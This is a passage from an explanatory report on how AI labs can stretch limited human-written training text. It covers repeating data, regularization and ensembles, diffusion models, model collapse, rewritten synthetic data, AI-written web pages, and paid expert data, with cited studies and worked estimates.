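where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* determines how fast the value decays, and their experiments put it at about 15.4. With four passes, R is 3, and the dataset is worth 1 + 15.4 × (1 − exp(−3 / 15.4)), or about 3.7 times its size.

| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Value of the last pass compared with fresh text |
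|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0% |

By this formula, the fivefold allowance for repetition in Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text corresponds to between five and six passes.

The first few repeats lower a model's quality very little compared with fresh text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Later passes are a poor use of compute. Forty passes take 40 times the compute of one pass but help only as much as a single pass over 15.2 times as much fresh text.

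Under the formula, extra passes can never make a model worse. This is a serious flaw, because in the experiments they sometimes did. Muennighoff and colleagues left most of those runs out when they fitted the formula. They expected that better training methods could prevent the damage.

### When more training makes a model worse

A model overfits when it memorizes details of its training text that don't help it predict other text. Its loss on the training text keeps falling, but its loss on text it wasn't trained on starts to rise. Large models overfit sooner because they can memorize more.

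Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added this effect to Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their formula is

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + P × R × N / U

D counts every token the model processes, including repeats, so repeating text still reduces the penalty for too little data. But the last term adds a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token. P is a constant that depends on the training method.

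The formulas imply different ways to spend compute when the amount of text is fixed. Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that was optimal under each formula for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
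|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The model that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula recommended reached a perplexity of about 19. Doubling the compute to train a larger model for two more passes over the text gave a worse result.

Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite: smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the older formula's starting point, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and fitted the new runs poorly. When they refitted the starting point to Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch runs, the two analyses agreed.

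Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition more directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* For each model size, they trained on several amounts of fresh text, then found how much fresh text gave the same loss as a repeated run. Their main set of models had 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four to five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the average would take about 25 epochs to fall to half.

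Part of this gap arises because Chai and Xiong trained without any protection against overfitting, so their results are closer to a lower limit on what repetition can achieve.

They also found that the best number of epochs depends on whether the dataset grows with the model. Given the same billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters did best after about four. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed near four for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A lab that keeps enlarging its models after its supply of text has stopped growing can therefore repeat the text fewer times with each new model.

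The order in which a lab repeats text also matters. Going through one part of the dataset many times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while four ordinary epochs at 20 tokens per parameter raised it by about 0.01 relative to fresh text. Code also tolerated less repetition than prose, probably because it is more predictable and easier to memorize.

### Getting more out of 200 million tokens

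In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 1,600 novels.

The baseline was the usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model, with the number of epochs tuned for each model size. This soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The baseline's best loss was 3.75.

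The first improvement was stronger regularization, meaning methods that discourage overfitting. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Training keeps restoring the parameters that capture patterns found throughout the text, while those that capture quirks of single pages tend to fade. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best setting for the largest models in this study was about 30 times higher. With stronger weight decay, loss fell steadily as models grew, and a curve fitted through four model sizes levelled off at 3.43.

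They then trained ensembles, which are groups of models that differ only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they read the text. An ensemble predicts the next token by averaging its models' predictions. This helps because each model picks up somewhat different patterns, and averaging cancels some of their individual mistakes. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than 3.43, the projected limit for a single model of any size. Ensembles of many models worked best when each model overfitted a little, with twice the epochs and half the weight decay that would be best for a model used alone.

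Kim and colleagues estimated that an ensemble with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17. The baseline would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The baseline already repeats its text, so this gain comes on top of the gains from ordinary repetition. However, the estimate extrapolates twice from small numbers of runs. The best ensemble they trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and the baseline would need 3.75 times as much text to match it.

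An ensemble takes a lot of compute to use because every model in it has to run for each token. Distillation can reduce that compute by training one smaller model, the student, to imitate the ensemble, but the lab still has to train every model in the ensemble first. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a student on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The student had 300 million parameters, an eighth of the ensemble's total, and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size.

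Kim and colleagues also tried the methods on an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which they trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but some of that gain comes from better tuning. The model trained on the full dataset used the original training settings, and changing one of those settings raised the score of a model trained on the smaller dataset from 30.6% to 34.5% before any repetition.

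### Do diffusion models learn more from repetition?

A diffusion language model, unlike an ordinary one, learns by filling in blanks. The training program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. The program hides different tokens on each pass, so the same passage gives the model a new exercise every time.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model stopped improving after 50 epochs, at a loss of 3.71. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting. For diffusion models, up to 100 passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text. They estimated R* at about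 500 for diffusion models and about 31 for ordinary ones. The estimate for ordinary models is about twice the 15.4 that Muennighoff and colleagues found, so R* depends heavily on the experiment even for the same kind of model.

The likely explanation is that diffusion models learn to predict tokens in many different orders. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained ordinary models on 16 different orders, the loss came close to that of diffusion models.

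The comparison was unfair to ordinary models, though, because both kinds used the standard weight decay of 0.1. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated it on 100 million tokens with much stronger weight decay:

| Model with 257 million parameters | Loss with standard weight decay | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
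| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The advantage of diffusion disappeared, so most of the original gap evidently came from ordinary models overfitting for lack of regularization. The remaining difference doesn't show that ordinary models are better, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss.

Hiding tokens still helps somewhat. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, while keeping the strong weight decay. This lowered the loss at every model size they tried, and they estimate it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The method requires extra computation during training but not when people use the model.

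Diffusion models do eventually overfit, although it can take a very long time. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this with more than 20,000 runs in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*. They predict that a 10-billion-parameter model could train on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before it got worse. They also found that diffusion models need two to five times as much text as ordinary language models when the text is used only once, so a lab with plenty of text has little reason to switch.

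The compute that diffusion models need to overtake ordinary ones grows faster than the square of the amount of unique text. If Prabhudesai and colleagues' formula held for 100 trillion tokens, overtaking them would take about 5 × 10³² FLOP, a million times the compute used for Grok 4. By Ni and colleagues' formula, a diffusion model would reach its lowest possible loss on the same amount of text at about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 10,000 times less. A diffusion model can hardly need more compute to catch up with ordinary models than to reach its own lowest loss, so at least one of these extrapolations must be badly wrong.

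### Repeating only part of the data

Labs rarely need to repeat all of their training text. A developer may have plenty of general web text but little good mathematics or Swahili text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues studied this situation in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), using more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. Most runs mixed a small amount of German text with English text that never ran out.

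The models could train on the German text 15 to 20 times before further repetition made their German worse. The steady supply of new English text apparently kept them from overfitting. Larger models overfitted the German sooner but still reached a lower minimum loss.

If this holds at larger scale, subjects with little text are less of a problem than one would expect from their token counts. Common Crawl contains at most 650 billion tokens of mathematics. Repeating them 15 times could supply nearly 10 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the tokens needed for a compute-optimal training run the size of Grok 4's.

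Lowering the quality threshold can work better than repeating the best text. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of a web dataset, only 26 million tokens, with the top 10%. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best model trained on the top 10% had a loss of 2.33 on high-quality text, compared with 2.80 for the best model trained on the top 1%. This agrees with Mohri and colleagues' finding that the best filter becomes looser as compute grows.

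Accidental repetition can do more harm. Web datasets still contain copies after deduplication, and some pages may occur hundreds of times. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues imitated this in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) by drawing 90% of the training tokens from fresh documents and 10% from a small pool of repeated ones. They kept total compute fixed and varied the size of the pool, which changed the number of repeats.

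The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. Repeating a large pool a few times is almost like using fresh text, and memorizing a tiny pool takes little of the model's capacity. In between, the pool is small enough to memorize but large enough that memorizing it takes up a lot of capacity. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was around 100 to 150 repeats. Repeated text made up only a tenth of the training tokens, but the model's loss matched that of a model trained without repeats on two-thirds of the compute.

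The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model, with 34 million parameters, to about 155 for the largest. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because by about 60 billion parameters the fitted formula would have each document appear less than once. Still, the trend suggests that a few dozen copies of a page could harm a large model even if they don't harm a small one.

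Texts with the same meaning can act as duplicates even if their wording differs. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how a text and its translation would change a model's parameters during training. In weak models, the two changes were barely more alike than those from unrelated texts. In stronger models, they pushed the parameters in similar directions. A page and its French translation are therefore closer to duplicates for a more capable model, so the effective size of a dataset shrinks as models improve.

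Kazdan and colleagues also trained models of increasing size on text drawn from fixed pools of documents. A small pool hardly affected small models but hurt larger ones badly. The larger models trained for longer and so repeated the pool more often, so they may not have been more sensitive to each repeat. Even so, a lab that used small test runs to predict how a large run would turn out could be misled.

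### From millions of tokens to trillions

Kim and colleagues trained on at most 1.6 billion unique tokens, a tiny dataset by frontier standards. The web may contain 100 trillion good tokens, about 60,000 times as many. The benefit of their methods stayed roughly constant across the eightfold range of dataset sizes they tested. Their fitted curves imply that it would remain so with more data, but each point on those curves is itself an extrapolation.

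Repetition may work less well at large scale because the benefit of more text shrinks as datasets grow, while the penalty for repeating it may not. In Chai and Xiong's results and in Lovelace and colleagues' simplest formula, the penalty for a given number of epochs depends on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, so it stays the same in larger runs if that ratio does. If the data term in the scaling law falls with a typical exponent of 0.3, quadrupling a dataset of 100 trillion tokens helps about a thirtieth as much as quadrupling one of a billion. A penalty that cancelled a tenth of the gain at a billion tokens would then cancel all of it at 100 trillion.

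Chai and Xiong's data offer a limited test of this. They compared models with 45 million and 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with half the tokens coming from text repeated eight times. The penalty for repetition was 21% smaller for the larger model on code and 33% smaller on web text. By the same exponent, the benefit of extra text would have shrunk by about 60%. The penalty seems to shrink more slowly than the benefit, at least without regularization.

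Results from larger models are somewhat encouraging. Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model did almost as well with four epochs on 44 billion tokens as with the same amount of training on fresh text. They also cite Galactica, a scientific model from Meta with up to 120 billion parameters, which kept improving through 4.25 epochs. But nobody trained a Galactica model on the same amount of fresh text for comparison, and no one has published such a comparison using trillions of unique tokens.

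The cost of compute also limits how many times a lab would want to repeat its text. The table assumes 100 trillion unique tokens and 20 processed tokens per parameter. The dates assume that compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in July 2025. The effective data is calculated with Muennighoff and colleagues' formula.

| Passes | Effective data (tokens) | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 | Date |
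|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 times | 2026 |
| 4 | 370 trillion | 5 × 10²⁸ | 100 times | 2028 |
| 16 | 1,060 trillion | 8 × 10²⁹ | 1,500 times | 2030 |
| 40 | 1,520 trillion | 5 × 10³⁰ | 10,000 times | 2031 |

Going from 4 passes to 40 multiplies compute by 100 but effective data by only four. With fresh text, four times the data would require about 16 times the compute. The later rows also overstate the gain because they ignore overfitting, which is a concern at 40 passes, where the model would have more parameters than there are unique tokens.

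Epoch AI estimates that electric power would allow a training run of at most 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030, which corresponds to between 3 and 26 passes over the text. At the low end, repeated text should be nearly as good as fresh text if the results of the small experiments hold at that scale. At the high end, the value of repetition would depend heavily on regularization.

Strong weight decay is the cheapest remedy for overfitting, adding almost nothing to the cost of a run. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, raising it tenfold cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. But it made single-epoch training worse, and gave a net benefit only with well over 100 times the compute needed for one compute-optimal pass. For 100 trillion tokens, that would be roughly 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which labs would reach around the end of 2029. More moderate weight decay would help earlier.

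Ensembles take much more compute. If each of Kim and colleagues' five largest models trained for 16 epochs, as their tuning rule implies, the ensemble took about 11,000 times the compute of one compute-optimal pass over the same text. On 100 trillion tokens, the same approach would take more than 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, far above Epoch AI's highest estimate for 2030. A lab could get part of the benefit from two or three models, but it would have to compare that with using the compute for one larger model or for reinforcement learning.

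The claim that repetition soon stops helping therefore understates the value of the first few passes, and labs probably won't have the compute for more than those in the next two years. Better methods could make later passes useful too, but even large gains in data efficiency would delay a shortage of text only for a limited time. If Kim and colleagues' full 5.17-fold gain applied to the whole web without extra compute, datasets growing 2.4-fold a year would use it up in less than two years.

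## Training on text written by models

When human writing runs short, a lab can also use synthetic data, which is training data that a model has written or transformed. Some developers already use trillions of tokens of it. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the start-up Arcee, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Arcee's largest model drew on a mixture of 20 trillion tokens, so about 40% of the mixture may have been synthetic.

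A premise of the data argument is that nothing else teaches a model as well as fresh human text. Whether synthetic data can teach a model anything new depends on how the developer makes it, though it seems an unlikely exception because the model that writes it learned from human text.

### Four ways to make synthetic data

In rewriting, a model turns an existing page into clearer prose, a table, or questions and answers. The facts come from the page, but new wording can still help because a model trained on a fact in several forms is less likely to memorize one particular sentence. The rewriting model may also add details from its own training, some of which will be wrong.

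A developer can instead ask the generator for new text on a topic, such as a textbook chapter on the laws of motion. The information in that text comes from the generator's training data and the prompt. If the new model is trained on the same web pages as the generator, the chapter gives it a summary of text it already has, plus the generator's mistakes.

Checking answers adds information that the model that wrote them lacked. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of maths problem one time in eight. If a program can recognize the right answers, the developer can train the next model on only those, which raises the share of right answers in the training data from 12.5% to 100%. The next model can then become better than the one that wrote its training data.

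Distillation gives a student model abilities that a stronger model gained from data, feedback and compute the student's developer may not have. For example, SK Telecom trained its latest model on 8.2 trillion tokens, some of them generated by its own models and by stronger open models, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

Distillation does little to relieve a shortage of text at the frontier, where a lab has no stronger model to copy except its own unreleased ones. Copying a rival's model by asking it questions also yields little text. MiniMax allegedly extracted 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each contained 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 13 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Llama 3's pretraining data. That is far too little to replace web text, but it could be very useful in post-training, which depends more on good examples than on quantity.

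### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is what Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). They found that when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, rare content disappears first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

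It can happen even if every model learns perfectly. Take a dataset of 1,000 statements and a model that learns exactly how common each one is. The model writes a new dataset by drawing 1,000 statements at random, the next model learns from those, and so on. For a statement that occurs once in the original, the chance that the first model never draws it is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

Once a statement is missing it can't come back, because no later model has seen it. The table shows how the losses add up.

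| Copies in the original dataset | Chance it is missing after 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

When models train on text written by earlier models, rare statements disappear from the data and more common ones replace them. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if this cycle continues long enough, a single statement takes over the whole dataset. Real models also collapse because they can't represent every pattern in the data and because their training methods introduce errors.

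To test this on language models, the team took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens from the articles, had it write the following 64, and trained the next generation on that output. The first model, trained on the real articles, had a perplexity of 34. Over nine generations trained on synthetic text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the last generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

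When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the models got only slightly worse. The experiment was also harsh because the models wrote by searching for highly probable continuations, which removes unusual wording faster than random sampling does.

### Keeping the original data

New text on the web mostly adds to the old text rather than replacing it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared replacing the training data in each generation with keeping all of it and adding more. The team trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Loss rose from one generation to the next when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the team added each new batch to the existing stories. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original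 stories, so this was not a test on human writing.

The team also proved a result for a much simpler kind of model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of squared error as the one before, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the dataset in generation n. Its random errors shift the model only 1/n as much, which adds 1/n² to the squared error. The total is then proportional to

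1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. There is also an intermediate case, in which developers discard the original data but have each model write a larger dataset than the last. Error then grows slowly but still has no limit.

| What each generation trains on | Squared error after 10 generations (first generation = 1) | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| The latest model's output | 10 | 100 |
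| Ever larger amounts of the latest model's output | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and all output so far | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Keeping the original data worked less well for images. A model that generated faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on accumulated data can avoid collapse but still end up worse than one trained on the real data alone, because synthetic text makes up too much of the total. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reviews work showing that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. In one of their experiments, 1% synthetic data was enough to cause collapse in a model with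 124 million parameters.

Part of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term only when error keeps growing over successive generations of models. Dohmatob and colleagues also apply it to lasting damage from a single round of training. A lab that wants to stretch its supply of text this year needs to know the effect of a single round, and experiments with rewritten text have mostly found that it helps.

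### How much rewriting helps

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Rephrasing the Web*. They had Mistral 7B, an open model, paraphrase pages from the C4 dataset in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. They gave it at most 300 tokens at a time because it often lost information from longer passages. Models trained on half original and half rewritten text learned about three times as fast as models trained on the original text alone.

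Their largest model averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding, compared with 47.4% for a model trained on the same 85 billion tokens of C4 but no rewritten text. Doubling the C4 text instead gave 47.3%. Because adding human text did not raise these scores, they are a poor measure of how much human text the rewriting could replace.

Several groups have since run larger or better controlled studies. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports on more than 1,000 models trained on different data mixtures. *BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) compares the company's own method with public datasets. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares instructions and rewriting models, using over a trillion generated tokens. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for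 Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) examines how far rewriting can stretch a small dataset.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Training data | Synthetic share | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.3 billion | up to 300 billion tokens | 50% | about 3 times faster |
| Kang and colleagues | 3 billion | up to 200 billion tokens | about 30% was best | 5–10 times faster with large datasets |
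| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 180 billion tokens | 40% | up to 7.7 times faster |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 6.2 billion | 21 billion tokens | 60–80% was best | test score of 17.2, compared with 13.8 for the best web dataset |
| Yu and Xiong | 2 billion | up to 4 billion unique tokens | varied | 3.4–5.2 times the effective data of repetition |

The size of the speedup depends on the baseline. Kang and colleagues compared rewriting with unfiltered Common Crawl, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. DatologyAI's figure of 7.7 is relative to RedPajama, a lightly filtered dataset, while DatologyAI rewrote pages it had already selected for quality. Its method was only 2.7 times as fast as training on a strong synthetic dataset from Nvidia. DatologyAI also sells this service, so it has an interest in reporting large gains.

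Rewritten text works best when mixed with original text. Kang and colleagues found that training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web pages. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on pages rewritten as tutorials scored 12.3, while one trained on an equal mixture of tutorials and web text scored 14.3. The web text mainly restored the model's common sense about everyday situations, which tutorials and tables rarely describe.

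The best share of model-written text probably varies between studies because they measured success differently. Kang and colleagues measured loss on a varied collection of existing text, which favours training data that resembles ordinary writing. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark questions, and training on question-and-answer text helps with those. Their table format raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered scores on tests of common sense.

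Rewriting takes compute that a lab could have spent on more training. But in Yu and Xiong's earlier study, *RePro* (2025), a model trained partly on rewritten text beat one trained only on the best original text, even though both used the same total compute. Rewriting is also getting cheaper. Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to make a dataset of 486 billion tokens. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take about 450,000 chip-hours, which would cost less than $1.5 million at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour.

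### Does rewriting replace missing text?

DatologyAI compared repeated, fresh and rewritten text by training billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. Training twice on 10 billion tokens of good web text gave an average score of 45.5%. Training once on 20 billion fresh tokens gave 46.2%. Training on 10 billion tokens plus a rewritten version of the same text gave 49.2%.

Rewriting therefore did much more than make up for the missing 10 billion tokens. Some of the extra gain may come from formats that resemble the tests. Some may also come from the rewriting model, which was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens. DatologyAI acknowledged this problem in a related test, where a model extended web pages instead of rewriting them.

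Other results suggest that the rewriting model's knowledge is not the main cause of the gain. If it were, larger rewriting models should produce better training data. Kang and colleagues found that a rewriter with 8 billion parameters did better than one with 3 billion, but that 70 billion brought no improvement over 8 billion. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit beyond 1 billion parameters. DatologyAI found that training on plain summaries of web pages improved a model almost as much as training on textbooks and stories that a much larger model had written from prompts. Packing more information into each token evidently accounts for part of the gain.

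However, even a model with a billion parameters is typically trained on trillions of tokens, many times more than the models in these experiments. A frontier model would have been trained on at least as much text as its rewriter, so it would have less to learn from the rewriter. The experiments may therefore overstate how much rewriting can help a frontier lab.

Yu and Xiong tried to exclude outside information. They trained their rewriting model with rewards for fluency, faithfulness to the source, and covering material the new model hadn't yet learned. They gave the new models only a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text. Rewriting was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much text as plain repetition, and the two larger models did better than models trained on the equivalent amount of fresh text. If the same gain applied to the whole web, and datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, it would postpone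 a shortage by 17 to 23 months. Kim and colleagues got a similar gain from stronger regularization and ensembles, but it is unclear whether a lab could get both gains in full.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), reports evidence from a much larger model. The team trained an early version of Kimi K2 further on Wikipedia-style text in three ways, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

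| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

Most of the gain came from the first rewriting. Going from one rewritten version to ten added only 1.5 points. In the actual training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection of text at most twice.

More versions of a text help only if they differ from one another. Niklaus and colleagues asked several models to turn web pages into maths problems. Of 10,000 outputs from Alibaba's Qwen 3, 7,619 began exactly the same way. SmolLM2, a model from Hugging Face, followed the instructions less closely, and in a smaller sample only 68% of its outputs had complete solutions. But its text was more varied, and models trained on it performed better.

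### Text without a source page

Text generated from prompts has a weaker record as training data than rewritten text. Kang and colleagues had a model write textbook chapters around keywords from Common Crawl. Models trained only on these chapters did notably worse than models trained on web pages, as theories of model collapse predict. Models trained on a mixture with one third textbook chapters overtook the web-only models after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on a mixture with two thirds never did.

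*It's All Training* (2026) reports a better result with SYNTH, a fully synthetic dataset built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH could answer questions without post-training. The same model trained on web pages gave no valid answers until after post-training, and even then scored at least ten points lower. But when Niklaus and colleagues compared datasets using the same amount of training, SYNTH scored 10.0 and the best web dataset scored 13.8. SYNTH was designed to teach a model to answer questions without post-training, so the choice of test probably explains much of the difference.

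### AI-written pages on the web

Labs also collect synthetic text without meaning to. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2019 and 2026. They estimate that by August 2026, 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI, compared with almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At the latest rate, it would reach half in late 2029.

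Programs that detect AI text make many mistakes, so the team corrected for them. Almost every page from before 2022 that a detector flags must be a false alarm, so the share of pre-2022 pages flagged shows roughly how often false alarms occur. Labelled examples show how much AI text the detectors miss. The correction assumes that these error rates are roughly the same for new pages and newer models.

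The 24% includes human writing polished with AI, so the share that models wrote from scratch is lower. But each snapshot contains many old pages, so the share among newly written pages must be higher. Visokay and colleagues cite a study that found AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly at small local papers.

AI text is most common on sites that few important sites link to, such as those of small businesses. It appeared on 27.5% of pages in this least connected group and 11.6% of pages on the most connected sites. It is also rarer on government and university sites than on commercial ones. A lab that favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less AI text.

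There is little sign so far that this text has ruined crawled data. Common Crawl and the labs still have copies of older pages, so human text accumulates as it did in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' more favourable case. If labs threw out every page with AI text, they would lose about a quarter of the web, and text would run out less than four months sooner at the usual growth of 2.4-fold a year. In practice, labs can't identify all AI text, and quality filters may even select for it because it is fluent.

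The greater harm may be to the supply of new information. A page that only restates what a model learned from older pages makes the web larger without adding anything for future models to learn. Counts of pages or tokens will increasingly overstate how fast the supply of useful training data is growing. Subjects that change quickly are most at risk, because older human text can't make up for a lack of new reporting.

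### Subjects without an answer key

A program can check a proof or run a piece of code, but it can't check a historical explanation or legal advice in the same way. For rewritten text, developers can at least compare the new version with its source. Yu and Xiong trained a small model to do this for part of their data, and its verdicts matched a larger model's 95% of the time. This comparison doesn't catch errors that were already in the source. Moonshot lists keeping facts accurate across varied subjects, avoiding invented details, and scaling to very large datasets as unsolved problems.

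For open-ended tasks, Moonshot had Kimi K2 judge its own answers against written criteria. The criteria add some information from outside, but the rest of the judgment comes from the model that wrote the answers. An imperfect judge also filters much less well than a program that recognizes every right answer. Suppose again that one answer in eight is good, and that the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Only 30% of the accepted answers are then good:

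(0.125 × 0.9) / (0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.3) = 0.30

Writing more answers doesn't change that percentage. If the judge keeps making the same kind of mistake, training on the accepted answers will teach that mistake to the next model.

No one has yet proven that synthetic text can make a frontier model better than the model that wrote the text in subjects like these. The controlled studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters and judged them mainly by loss and short test questions. Kang and colleagues note that their study had no in-depth human evaluation, no highly specialized tasks, and only one round of training. To settle the question, experts would have to compare long answers from large models trained with and without synthetic text, preferably over several generations of models.

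## Data made to order and data other than public text

Labs can also pay people to write new text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is nearly 90 trillion tokens, close to the 100 trillion good unique tokens that the web may contain. But the calculation includes no days off, and few people can write anything worth reading that fast, so matching the web would probably cost several times more.

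### What experts make for AI labs

Labs buy only tiny amounts of text. The San Francisco company Mercor hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to help train AI. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About two thirds of its revenue goes to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, puts their average pay above $85 an hour.

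At that rate, Mercor bought at most 4.8 million hours of work in six months, the equivalent of about 4,800 full-time employees. If the contractors had spent every hour typing at 40 words a minute, they would have produced about 14 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of Llama 3's training data. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, says its network has more than five million experts, so they worked at most about an hour each on average.

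Labs pay these rates for skill. AI Engineer's *Surge AI* describes another large supplier, whose experts record demonstrations of tasks such as navigating a website and compare pairs of answers so that a model can learn which answers people prefer. Surge also built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 maths problems with no more text than a few novels, which OpenAI used to train and measure mathematical reasoning.

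Experts also write rubrics, which are lists of points that a good answer should cover. A model can then use one expert's rubric to check many answers. If a lawyer spends two hours on a rubric at $85 an hour, and a lab uses it to score 64 answers in each of five training runs, the lawyer's work costs about 53 cents per answer.

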